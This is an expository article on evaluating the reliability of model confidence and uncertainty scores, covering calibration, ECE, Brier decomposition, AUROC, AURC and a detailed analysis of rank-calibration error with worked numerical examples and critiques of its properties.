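# Rank-calibration and the measurement of how reliable a model's confidence is

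## What a confidence score is and the two main ways to judge it

A confidence score is a number attached to a model's answer that is higher when the model rates the answer as more likely to be right. It often lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. An uncertainty measure is higher when the model is less sure, and it may have any range. People use both to decide which answers to act on and which to have someone check. Judging whether a score is good enough for this requires looking at many answers. One wrong answer at 70% confidence doesn't show that the score is unreliable, since about three in ten answers at that level should be wrong.

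Researchers mostly judge confidence scores on two properties, calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of answers given 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the score's scale. A score can have either property fully and lack the other entirely, which makes it hard to find a single measure that works across tasks and fields. Rank-calibration, a more recent candidate for such a measure, requires only that answers with lower uncertainty be better on average.

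### Where the numbers come from

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or toad. Its last layer produces a raw number $z_k$ (a logit) for each label $k$, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses that largest value as the confidence, which is the usual choice.

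A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list. Each token has a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole answer. The negative logarithm of this likelihood is a common measure of uncertainty. Longer answers tend to have lower likelihoods even when the model is fairly sure of each token. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a likelihood of about 0.35. Many evaluators therefore divide the logarithm by the number of tokens. A more serious problem is that likelihood applies to a specific wording, so the probability of a single answer is split among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris".

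Semantic entropy is a way round this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to the same question and had another model check them for entailment. If answer A implies answer B and B implies A, the two go into one group. With $p(c)$ as the probability of group $c$, the measure is the spread over meanings:

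$$-\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

If nine of ten samples mean Paris and one means Lyon, the entropy calculated from these frequencies is 0.33. If all ten meant different things, it would be 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues used frequencies this way for GPT-4, which did not expose its token probabilities at the time. On models where they could compare the two methods, using frequencies worked about as well as the full calculation.

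The measure detects answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next, but not a misconception that the model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then zero. The grouping can also be too strict. When the question was the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, "1 October 1998" and "1998" were put in separate groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful. The entropy is also calculated for each question rather than each answer, so good and bad answers to the same question get the same value.

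Confidence can also be computed from agreement among samples, without entropy. If seven of ten samples reach the same final answer, the confidence is 0.7. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a graded version, in which a second model rates the similarity of every pair of answers from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty is one minus the average similarity.

Another kind of score is stated confidence, which the user gets by asking the model how sure it is. The reply may be a number or a phrase, and *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests the two separately. Some methods combine stated confidence with the model's token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lets the model begin its stated confidence with "0." and then reads the probabilities of all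 ten digits that could come next. It treats each digit as the midpoint of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85, and weights each midpoint by the digit's probability. If 8 has probability 0.6 and 9 has 0.4, the score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89, whereas the written text would show only an 8 or a 9.

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* that many companies offer their models only through an interface that hides the internals. This limits the choice to methods that work from text, because the others need the model's raw numbers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects conflicting findings on which kind of method is better: one team found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, another found token probabilities better on less common questions, and a third preferred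 agreement among samples. It also shows that the best method can change with the measure used, even when the answers are the same, so the measure needs to be chosen as carefully as the confidence score.

### Calibration, the reliability diagram and ECE

Write $C$ for the confidence of an answer. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ that it takes,

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid C = p) = p$$

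A reliability diagram shows whether a score meets this condition. The evaluator collects answers whose correctness is known, sorts them into bins by confidence, and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's confidence. If the score is calibrated, the points fall on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence (too few right answers for the confidence), and points above it mean underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap from the diagonal may involve very few answers.

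Expected calibration error (ECE) repairs that by weighting. With $N$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of them,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of right answers in the bin and conf is the average confidence there. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine pictures and five bins. The top bin holds three predictions with an average confidence of 0.867. Two of them are right, so the gap is 0.2, and the bin adds a third of that to the total because it holds three of the nine predictions. The total over all bins is about 0.104, so confidence is off by about ten percentage points on average. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

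ECE can differ greatly between confidence scores for the same questions. On AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE in African languages of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were essentially equal. Stated confidence still had the higher error on questions where both prompts led to the same choice, so different answers cannot fully explain the gap.

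### The Brier score and its three parts

ECE compares groups. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist who proposed it in 1950, compares each confidence $c_i$ with its own outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - a_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Its expected value is smallest when the confidence equals the true probability of being right, so nobody gains by exaggerating or hedging. That was the point for Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted a scoring scheme that weather forecasters could not play. (His version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are double those of the formula above. Ten rain forecasts in his example score 0.19, where repeating the average rate of 0.3 every day would have scored 0.42.)

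The single number mixes several things, and a partition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy pulls them apart. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the form for one confidence per answer. Put all answers with the same confidence $c_t$ in a group of size $n_t$, call the share of right answers in that group $a_t$, and call the overall accuracy $\bar a$. Then

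$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{base uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (c_t - a_t)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_t n_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Base uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Reliability is a squared calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution, where higher is better, increases when the confidence scores sort answers into groups with very different accuracy.

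*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes the same split using a forecaster who sorts cases into bins and then labels each bin. Calibration is only about the labels. The forecaster's skill at the subject shows in the sorting, which stays the same when the labels change, as long as different bins keep different labels.

### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures sorting directly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the two scores,

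$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-)$$

The second term gives ties half credit, as in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), so a score that never varies gets 0.5, the same as guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over the thirty combinations of task and model that Farquhar and colleagues tried, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

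AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes AUROC for this and calls ranking less useful for deployment than calibration. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how the deployed system uses the scores.

In selective prediction, the system answers when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold is lowered from its strictest setting. The area under this curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Ordering the answers randomly gives a flat curve at the model's overall error rate.

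*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) proved that AURC is also a weighted error rate. Each mistake has weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the fraction of answers with confidence no higher than the mistake's. A mistake in the middle of the ranking has weight 0.69, and one that ranks above 90% of the answers has weight 2.30. The weights average 1 over all answers, so a good ordering lowers AURC by putting mistakes at low confidence, where they have the least weight.

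AURC and AUROC are closely related when two models have the same accuracy. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, in this case, one model's ROC curve dominates the other's exactly when its risk-coverage curve does. This relationship doesn't hold when the accuracies differ, because AURC also improves when a model makes fewer mistakes.

### Two scores for the same answers

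Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Confidence score 1 is 0.70 for every answer. Confidence score 2 is 0.99 for each right answer and 0.85 for each wrong one.

| Measure | Score 1 (always 0.70) | Score 2 (0.99 if right, 0.85 if wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.262 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.217 |
| Reliability part of the Brier score (lower is better) | 0 | 0.217 |
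| Resolution part of the Brier score (higher is better) | 0 | 0.210 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | about 0.05 |

The ECE of Score 2 is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.262, because right answers are underconfident by only 0.01 and wrong ones have 85% confidence when they should have none. This calculation needs bins narrow enough to separate 0.85 from 0.99. With five equal bins, both values fall in the top bin and the ECE drops to 0.248, a small example of why ECE is hard to estimate. The AURC of about 0.05 is the lowest that any score can reach at 70% accuracy. That figure comes from increasing coverage one answer at a time, with ties in random order. Using only the two thresholds that Score 2 offers gives 0.09.

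Score 1 is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting, while Score 2 sorts perfectly but is badly miscalibrated. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, with Score 1's very slightly better, so you can't see these opposite faults from the Brier score alone.

Which fault matters depends on how the score is used. Someone who trusts any answer scored above 0.8 will accept every answer under Score 2, including all 30 wrong ones, which is a strong reason to care about calibration wherever people take the number at face value. But someone with a batch of already checked answers would notice that a threshold of 0.9 on Score 2 separates right from wrong completely. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, takes this second approach. An algorithm picks the threshold that keeps the error rate under a chosen target, and the better score is the one that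 lets the system answer more questions at that target. Any threshold on Score 1 would either accept every answer or reject every answer.

The faults also differ in how easy they are to fix. Foster and Hart describe a retrospective fix that replaces each forecast with how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that forecast. This changes 0.99 to 1 and 0.85 to 0, which lowers Score 2's Brier score from 0.217 to 0. Score 1 stays at 0.210 because relabelling can't split a single bin. But the fix needs known outcomes, and the frequencies may shift later. Someone who uses a model in a new field without checked answers can't rely on it, which is one reason *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) requires a reliable score to meet both conditions.

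### Origins in weather forecasting and psychology

Most of these ideas are older than machine learning. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, attached weights to his weather predictions and reported that 98.5% of the "almost certain" ones came true, against 78.7% of the "doubtful" ones. Brier's 1950 paper includes a table of 85 rain forecasts in which rain became steadily more frequent as the forecast probability rose, but came only half the time when the forecast was 80% or more, so the forecasts were in the right order but poorly calibrated. Psychologists studied the same question in human judgement. A review by Lichtenstein and colleagues, published as a book chapter in 1977, found overconfidence in most tasks and good calibration among experienced weather forecasters. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* gives the typical result as 75% right when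 people claim a probability of 0.9. The 1977 review also describes a "mean absolute discrepancy score" from 1961 that is essentially ECE. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) compared calibration with what they called refinement. A forecaster who gives the long-run rate of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but lacks refinement. They also discuss an early relative of rank-calibration, Vardeman and Meeden's notion of "semi-calibrated" forecasters, for whom the frequency of rain never falls as the forecast rises.

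### Why language models strain these tools

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score in the form above all assume that each answer is either right or wrong. That holds for a multiple-choice question or a sum, but a summary or a paragraph of explanation is better or worse by degrees. The correctness function, the rule that scores an answer, then returns a graded value, often from a measure such as Rouge-L, which scores word overlap with a reference answer. To use these older measures, an evaluator has to pick a cut-off and count every answer that scores above it as right.

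Huang and colleagues showed that the cut-off for counting an answer as correct can change which uncertainty measure looks best. They ran GPT-3.5-turbo on 11,322 trivia questions, scored the answers with Rouge-L, and computed AUROC for several uncertainty measures at different cut-offs. The negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other measures when the cut-off was below 0.2, but best when it was above 0.8. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* replies, in effect, that existing metrics work directly wherever a standard threshold exists. That seems right, but Huang and colleagues saw no principled way to set a threshold for text with graded scores.

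The other difficulty is that the scores have different ranges. In the same experiment, semantic entropy could exceed 100, while one minus the average similarity can never exceed 1. ECE subtracts confidence from accuracy, so it needs both on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator could convert entropy to that scale with a formula, but different formulas would give different ECEs for the same ranking of the same answers, so the result would depend as much on the formula as on the model.

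AURC comes closest to avoiding both problems, since it uses only the order of the scores and can average a graded loss as well as a count of errors. But it still depends on the quality of the model's answers. At 70% accuracy, even a perfect ordering gives an AURC of 0.05, while a model that is nearly always right gets a low AURC from almost any score. Huang and colleagues proposed rank-calibration to keep the use of order and graded quality while judging the score separately from the model's performance.

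## Rank-calibration: its definition, calculation and proved properties

Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that needs no cut-off for correctness, works with uncertainty values in any range and doesn't depend on how good the model's answers are. Their measure ranks the same answers by uncertainty and by expected quality, then compares only the two rankings.

### The definition

Take all the answers that have the same uncertainty $u$ and average their correctness. Huang and colleagues call the result the regression function:

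$$\mathrm{reg}(u) = \mathbb{E}[\text{correctness} \mid U = u]$$

If each answer is either right or wrong, $\mathrm{reg}(u)$ is the accuracy at uncertainty level $u$. If the correctness function gives grades, $\mathrm{reg}(u)$ is the average grade at that level. Ideally, $\mathrm{reg}(u)$ falls whenever $u$ rises.

Uncertainty and correctness may be on unrelated scales, so the definition compares percentiles. Suppose $\mathrm{reg}$ does always fall. Then the answers with uncertainty of at most $u$ are exactly the answers whose expected correctness is at least $\mathrm{reg}(u)$, and the two shares are equal:

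$$P(U \le u) = P(\mathrm{reg}(U) \ge \mathrm{reg}(u))$$

An answer among the least uncertain 10% is then also among the top 10% for expected correctness. An uncertainty measure is rank-calibrated if this equation holds for every value $u$ that it takes. The rank-calibration error (RCE) is the average gap between the two sides:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Bigl[\,\bigl|P_{U'}(\mathrm{reg}(U') \ge \mathrm{reg}(U)) - P_{U'}(U' \le U)\bigr|\,\Bigr]$$

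Here $U$ is the uncertainty of one randomly drawn answer and $U'$ is the uncertainty of another. For a confidence score $C$, where higher is better, the second probability becomes $P(C' \ge C)$.

Two trivia answers from GPT-3.5-turbo illustrate the percentiles. The model correctly named Roberta Flack as the singer of two hits, and wrongly said that NASA had announced "possible signs of life" on Mars, when the announcement was about flowing water. Negative log-likelihood ranked the right answer at the 5th percentile of uncertainty and the wrong one at the 93rd, while semantic entropy ranked them at the 86th and 81st. Huang and colleagues present this as a case where the likelihood is more reliable, but two answers can't establish that, because rank-calibration is defined by averages. A rank-calibrated measure can give some wrong answers low uncertainty, as long as answers with low uncertainty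 are right more often than those with higher uncertainty.

### Estimating RCE from a set of answers

Nobody knows the true $\mathrm{reg}(u)$, and a continuous measure may never give two answers the same uncertainty, so there is nothing to average at a single value. Huang and colleagues therefore group answers with similar uncertainty:

1. Sort the answers by uncertainty and cut them into $B$ bins of equal size. The paper uses 20 bins, so its 11,322 trivia questions give about 566 answers per bin.
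2. In each bin $b$, calculate the average uncertainty $\bar u_b$ and the average correctness $\bar a_b$.
3. Find the share of the other $B-1$ bins whose average uncertainty is no higher than $\bar u_b$. This is the bin's uncertainty percentile.
4. Find the share of the other bins whose average correctness is at least $\bar a_b$. This is its correctness percentile, counted from the best.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two percentiles and average it over the bins.

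As a formula, for bins of exactly equal size:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RCE}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\frac{\#\{b' \ne b : \bar a_{b'} \ge \bar a_b\}}{B-1} - \frac{\#\{b' \ne b : \bar u_{b'} \le \bar u_b\}}{B-1}\right|$$

*Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) restates this estimate for machine-written radiology reports. Its version also compares each bin with itself, which adds one to both counts and so doesn't change the result.

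The estimate doesn't capture ranking errors within a bin, so it misses more of them when there are fewer bins. With more bins, each contains fewer answers, and chance can then put bins with similar true accuracies in the wrong order. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyse the estimate's statistical behaviour.

Huang and colleagues also propose the indication diagram. The horizontal axis shows the percentile of uncertainty, and a bar for each bin shows the percentile of its expected correctness, with the best at the top. For a rank-calibrated measure, the tops of the bars follow the line from top left to bottom right. If a bar ends below the line, the answers in that bin are worse than their uncertainty suggests, and if it rises above the line, they are better. The RCE measures the total mismatch, and the diagram shows where it occurs. For GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia,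 for example, they found that one measure based on the similarity of sampled answers assigned high uncertainty to many good answers.

### Two scores in five bins

Suppose 64% of a model's answers are right, and an evaluator sorts all the answers into five equal bins, once by uncertainty score A and once by uncertainty score B.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in bin 1 (least uncertain) | 0.90 | 0.66 |
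| Accuracy in bin 2 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy in bin 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy in bin 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy in bin 5 (most uncertain) | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| RCE (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Resolution part of the Brier score (higher is better) | 0.046 | 0.0002 |
| Error rate in bins 1 and 2 together | 0.20 | 0.345 |

Score A has bins 2 and 3 in the wrong order. One of the four other bins is less uncertain than bin 2, so bin 2's uncertainty percentile is 0.25. Two bins have higher accuracy, so its correctness percentile is 0.50. Bin 3 has the same gap in the other direction, and the remaining bins have none. The estimated RCE is therefore (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.10. (If the score can take only five values, one per bin, the exact definition applies. Its percentiles are fifths rather than quarters, and RCE is 0.08.) The AUROC and resolution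 figures treat all answers in a bin as tied.

Score B has every bin in the right order and an RCE of 0, although its best and worst bins differ by only four percentage points in accuracy. Probably no user should prefer it. Someone who accepts only bins 1 and 2 gets 20% errors with Score A and 34.5% with Score B. Score A's error rate would fall to 15% if bin 3 came before bin 2, but RCE doesn't measure how much the misplaced bin matters. If the accuracies of bins 2 and 3 were 0.799 and 0.800, RCE would still be 0.10.

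The disagreement with AUROC is easier to see on the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the confidence threshold falls from its strictest value. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that this curve is concave, with a slope that never increases from left to right, exactly when the chance of being right never falls as confidence rises. Their proof uses the fact that the slope at each threshold equals the ratio of right to wrong answers at that confidence level, multiplied by a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. For the curve to be concave, this ratio must never increase as confidence falls.

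AUROC measures the area under the ROC curve, while RCE responds to dents in it. For Score A, the ratios of right to wrong answers are 9, 2.3, 4, 1 and 0.4. The rise from 2.3 to 4 makes a dent in the curve, but the area under it is still large. For Score B, the ratios fall smoothly from 1.9 to 1.6, so the curve has no dent but stays close to the diagonal that a random score would produce.

Dents in the curve can matter because a patient whose result looks more alarming may be less likely to be ill. Gneiting and Vogel quote medical researchers who consider it "irrational" to use such a score directly, and unethical in medical decisions. AUROC can still be high if the rest of the curve is good, which is a reason to check the order separately.

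### Rank-calibration as calibration without the scale

For answers that are either right or wrong, Huang and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that exactly one strictly decreasing function turns a rank-calibrated uncertainty measure into a confidence score that is calibrated in the ordinary sense. They also prove that, in the same setting, every strictly decreasing function of a calibrated confidence score is a rank-calibrated uncertainty measure.

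The function in the first half is $\mathrm{reg}$. If $u_1 < u_2$ are two levels of uncertainty, a smaller share of answers has uncertainty of at most $u_1$ than of at most $u_2$. Under rank-calibration, these shares equal the shares of answers that are at least as good as $\mathrm{reg}(u_1)$ and $\mathrm{reg}(u_2)$, respectively. A smaller share therefore reaches $\mathrm{reg}(u_1)$, so $\mathrm{reg}(u_1) > \mathrm{reg}(u_2)$ and $\mathrm{reg}$ is strictly decreasing.

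The confidence score $\mathrm{reg}(U)$ is calibrated. Because $\mathrm{reg}$ is strictly decreasing, each level of uncertainty gets its own confidence value, and that value is the accuracy at that level. No other strictly decreasing function $g$ gives a calibrated score. It also assigns each level its own confidence value, so answers with confidence $g(u)$ are right with frequency $\mathrm{reg}(u)$, and the score is calibrated only if $g(u) = \mathrm{reg}(u)$.

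The second half starts from a calibrated confidence score $C$ and takes $h(C)$ as the uncertainty, where $h$ is a strictly decreasing function. The answers with uncertainty $h(c)$ are exactly those with confidence $c$, so they are right with frequency $c$. A lower $h(c)$ means a higher $c$, so lower uncertainty always goes with higher accuracy.

Theorem 1 also explains why Score B gets a perfect result. Score B becomes perfectly calibrated when its bins are relabelled 0.66, 0.65, 0.64, 0.63 and 0.62. A score can be calibrated without separating good answers from bad ones. The same is true of rank-calibration, because it only removes calibration's requirement about the scale.

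The previous section compared a constant score of 0.70 with a score that assigns 0.99 to right answers and 0.85 to wrong ones. Under the definition of RCE, both have an RCE of 0, although their AUROCs are 0.5 and 1 respectively.

Finding the right function still requires labelled answers, because $\mathrm{reg}$ must be estimated from data. A user who knows only that a measure is rank-calibrated can tell which of two answers is likely to be more reliable, but not whether either is reliable enough to use.

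### Why RCE and ECE can take almost any pair of values

Theorem 1 concerns errors of exactly zero, and the connection between RCE and ECE does not hold for errors above zero. Proposition 1 of Huang and colleagues states that for any two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1/2, some confidence score has an RCE of $\alpha$ and an ECE of $\beta$.

Their proof uses only scores that carry no information, with the same accuracy at every level of confidence. For such a score, all answers tie for expected correctness, so each answer's correctness percentile is 1. The gap for an answer is then the share of answers with lower confidence. If a share $p_k$ of the answers has the $k$-th confidence value, the average gap is

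$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}{2}$$

This is half the chance that two randomly drawn answers have different confidence values. It depends only on the share of answers at each value, whereas ECE depends on how far those values are from the accuracy, so either can change without the other.

For example, suppose half the answers have confidence 0.45, half have 0.55, and 60% of each half are right. RCE is 0.25 and ECE is 0.10. If the confidence values are instead 0.40 and 0.60 and 90% of each half are right, RCE is still 0.25 but ECE is 0.40. The proof gets an RCE of 1/2 by using confidence values spread continuously over a range, so that two answers never share a value.

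The proposition's exclusion of zeros matters because, by Theorem 1, an ECE of exactly 0 forces RCE to be 0, whereas a tiny ECE does not guarantee a low RCE. For example, if confidence is spread evenly from 0.49 to 0.51 and 51% of the answers are right at every level, ECE is only 0.01 but RCE is 0.5. Rounding every confidence to 0.50 leaves ECE at 0.01 and reduces RCE to 0.

Huang and colleagues correctly use the proposition to show that RCE and ECE measure different things, but its proof also reveals a weakness in RCE. Every score in the proof has an AUROC of 0.5, because accuracy is the same at every score level. These scores are all equally useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, yet their RCE can take any value from just above 0 to 1/2.

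### Which corrections can change RCE

A common way to repair a miscalibrated score is to pass it through a function fitted on labelled answers. RCE uses only the order of the uncertainties, so a function that keeps that order can't change RCE.

Platt scaling is of this kind. It fits an S-shaped curve that turns a raw score $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(as+b)})$. When $a$ is above 0, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so Platt scaling leaves RCE unchanged even though it can greatly reduce ECE.

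Guo and colleagues describe temperature scaling as the simplest extension of Platt scaling to many labels. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. With two labels, it also preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, so RCE can't change. With three or more, the ranking and RCE can both change, because confidence depends on all the logits, not just the gap between the top two.

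*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which changing the temperature $T$ reverses the order of two inputs' confidences. The first input has logits −2, −3 and −3, so its two lower labels are tied. The second has logits 0, −0.1 and −3, so its top two labels are nearly tied and the third is far behind. The first input has the higher confidence at $T = 1$ (0.576 against 0.512) but the lower at $T = 3$ (0.411 against 0.428). *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example with four labels. An image with confidence 0.40 moves above one with 0.45 when the temperature drops to 0.3, and below one with 0.38 when the temperature rises to 3.

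It is less clear how often this happens in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* says it affects only a vanishingly small subset of inputs. That seems too strong, because the paper's condition covers only pairs whose confidences are exactly equal at the chosen temperature. A pair whose confidences cross at any temperature between 1 and the chosen one also ends up in a new order. Temperature scaling therefore can't change RCE when there are two labels, but may change it when there are more.

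Huang and colleagues recommend histogram binning because it can change the order in which a score ranks answers. They split the labelled answers in half and divide the range of uncertainty into bins. They then replace each answer's score with the average correctness of the first-half answers in its bin, and calculate RCE on the second half. If Score A's accuracies stayed the same on new answers, bin 2 would get 0.70 and bin 3 would get 0.80, which would put them in the right order. RCE would fall from 0.10 to 0 and AUROC would rise from 0.743 to 0.760. In their test on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, binning lowered the RCE of GPT-3.5's semantic entropy from 0.113 to 0.050 when they measured correctness by similarity to a reference answer. They caution that the correction applies only to the benchmark that supplied the labels.

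Binning also merges answers with different scores, which can lower RCE without improving anything. With a single bin, every answer gets the same score, so RCE is 0 by definition even though the scores carry no information. A lower RCE after binning is an improvement only if AUROC has not fallen.

Isotonic regression can improve rank-calibration, although Huang and colleagues also list it among the methods that can't. Their claim is true only if the fitted function is strictly monotone, which it usually isn't. The standard algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order. For Score A it would merge bins 2 and 3 into one group with a score of 0.75. The merged group ranks correctly against the others, so RCE is 0 by the definition, and AUROC rises to 0.752. According to Gneiting and Vogel, the new score is calibrated, and its ROC curve is the concave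 hull of the old one, with a straight line across each dent.

### Flat stretches and the ends of the scale

Merging lowers RCE because RCE penalises a score for separating answers that are equally good. The size of the penalty follows from the definition. The results in this part are derived here, except the value of 1/2 for a continuous uninformative score, which Huang and colleagues give.

Let $t$ be the percentile of uncertainty, which runs evenly from 0 to 1 if the measure is continuous. Suppose all answers between percentiles $a$ and $a+m$ have the same expected correctness, while less uncertain answers are better, more uncertain ones are worse, and the order outside the stretch is correct. For an answer in the stretch, the share of answers at least as good is $a+m$, whatever its position. The share no more uncertain is $t$. The stretch therefore adds

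$$\int_a^{a+m} (a+m-t)\,dt = \frac{m^2}{2}$$

A stretch that holds a tenth of the data adds 0.005 to the RCE, while one that holds half the data adds 0.125. A continuous score unrelated to correctness forms a single stretch with $m = 1$, so its RCE is 1/2.

A completely reversed score also has an RCE of 1/2. If accuracy rises steadily with uncertainty, and $t$ is the share of answers that are at most as uncertain as a given answer, the share at least as good is $1-t$. The average difference between the two shares, $|1-2t|$, is then 1/2. So an RCE of 1/2 alone doesn't show whether a score is worthless or could become excellent if its sign were changed. RCE can also exceed 1/2. For example, a continuous score has an RCE of 0.625 if the least uncertain three quarters of answers all have one accuracy and the remaining quarter all have a higher one.

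Even a very slight slope in the right direction can give a perfect RCE. If accuracy falls steadily from 0.6401 to 0.6399 across the whole range of uncertainty, RCE is 0. If accuracy is flat at 0.64, RCE is 1/2. No user could notice such a small difference in accuracy, and on real data, chance differences between bins would usually hide it.

The most awkward case is a continuous score that separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Suppose 70% of answers are right and every right answer has lower uncertainty than every wrong one, with no two uncertainties equal. Accuracy is then 1 throughout the first 70% of the ranking and 0 throughout the rest, and these two flat stretches give an RCE of 0.7²/2 + 0.3²/2 = 0.29. Having many answers doesn't remove this error, because all bins that contain only right answers have the same accuracy. With 20 bins, the estimate is about 0.28. The score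 therefore has a worse RCE than Score A and a far worse one than Score B.

| Uncertainty score | RCE by the definition | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The same value for every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Five equally common values, unrelated to accuracy | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Continuous, unrelated to accuracy | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Continuous, accuracy falls very slightly as uncertainty rises | 0 | just above 0.5 |
| Continuous, accuracy rises steadily with uncertainty | 0.50 | below 0.5 |
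| Continuous, all right answers ahead of all wrong ones, 70% right | 0.29 | 1 |
| One value for right answers and another for wrong ones | 0 | 1 |

A weaker condition would fix the case of the perfect score. A concave ROC curve and Vardeman and Meeden's older notion of semi-calibrated forecasts both require only that accuracy never move in the wrong direction, so they allow stretches where it is flat. But a continuous score unrelated to accuracy also meets this condition, because its accuracy is flat throughout. Huang and colleagues reasonably want that score to do badly. A rule based only on order can't reject it while accepting the perfect score, since both consist of flat stretches. They differ in the height of the step between stretches, and RCE doesn't use that height.

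Ties cause a further problem for the binned estimate. If every answer has the same score and an evaluator divides the answers into equal bins, every bin has the same average uncertainty. Every uncertainty percentile is then 1, while the bins' accuracy ranking is due to chance. The estimate is 1/2, although the definition gives 0. Ties are common because models often repeat a few round numbers when they state their confidence, and measures based on agreement can give many answers the same value when all the samples match. Evaluators who report RCE for such a score should say how they assigned tied answers to bins.

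### How far RCE meets its aims

RCE fully meets the aim of accepting uncertainty values in any range. It stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of those values, such as taking logarithms or squaring positive numbers.

RCE also needs no cut-off for correctness, but it depends on how the grades are spaced because it averages them within each bin. Suppose every answer in one bin has a grade of 0.5, while half the answers in another have 0.9 and half have 0.2. The mixed bin has the higher average, 0.55. Taking the square root of every grade keeps the answers in the same order of quality, but the averages become 0.71 for the uniform bin and 0.70 for the mixed one. This reverses the order of the bins, which can change the RCE.

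RCE meets its aim of independence from accuracy only in a limited sense. Subtracting 0.2 from every accuracy of Score A leaves its RCE at 0.10. But if a model is always right, accuracy is flat at 1, and any continuous uncertainty measure gets an RCE of 1/2. More generally, a better model may have a longer stretch of answers without mistakes, and RCE penalises that stretch. Comparing RCE between models of unequal accuracy therefore requires care.

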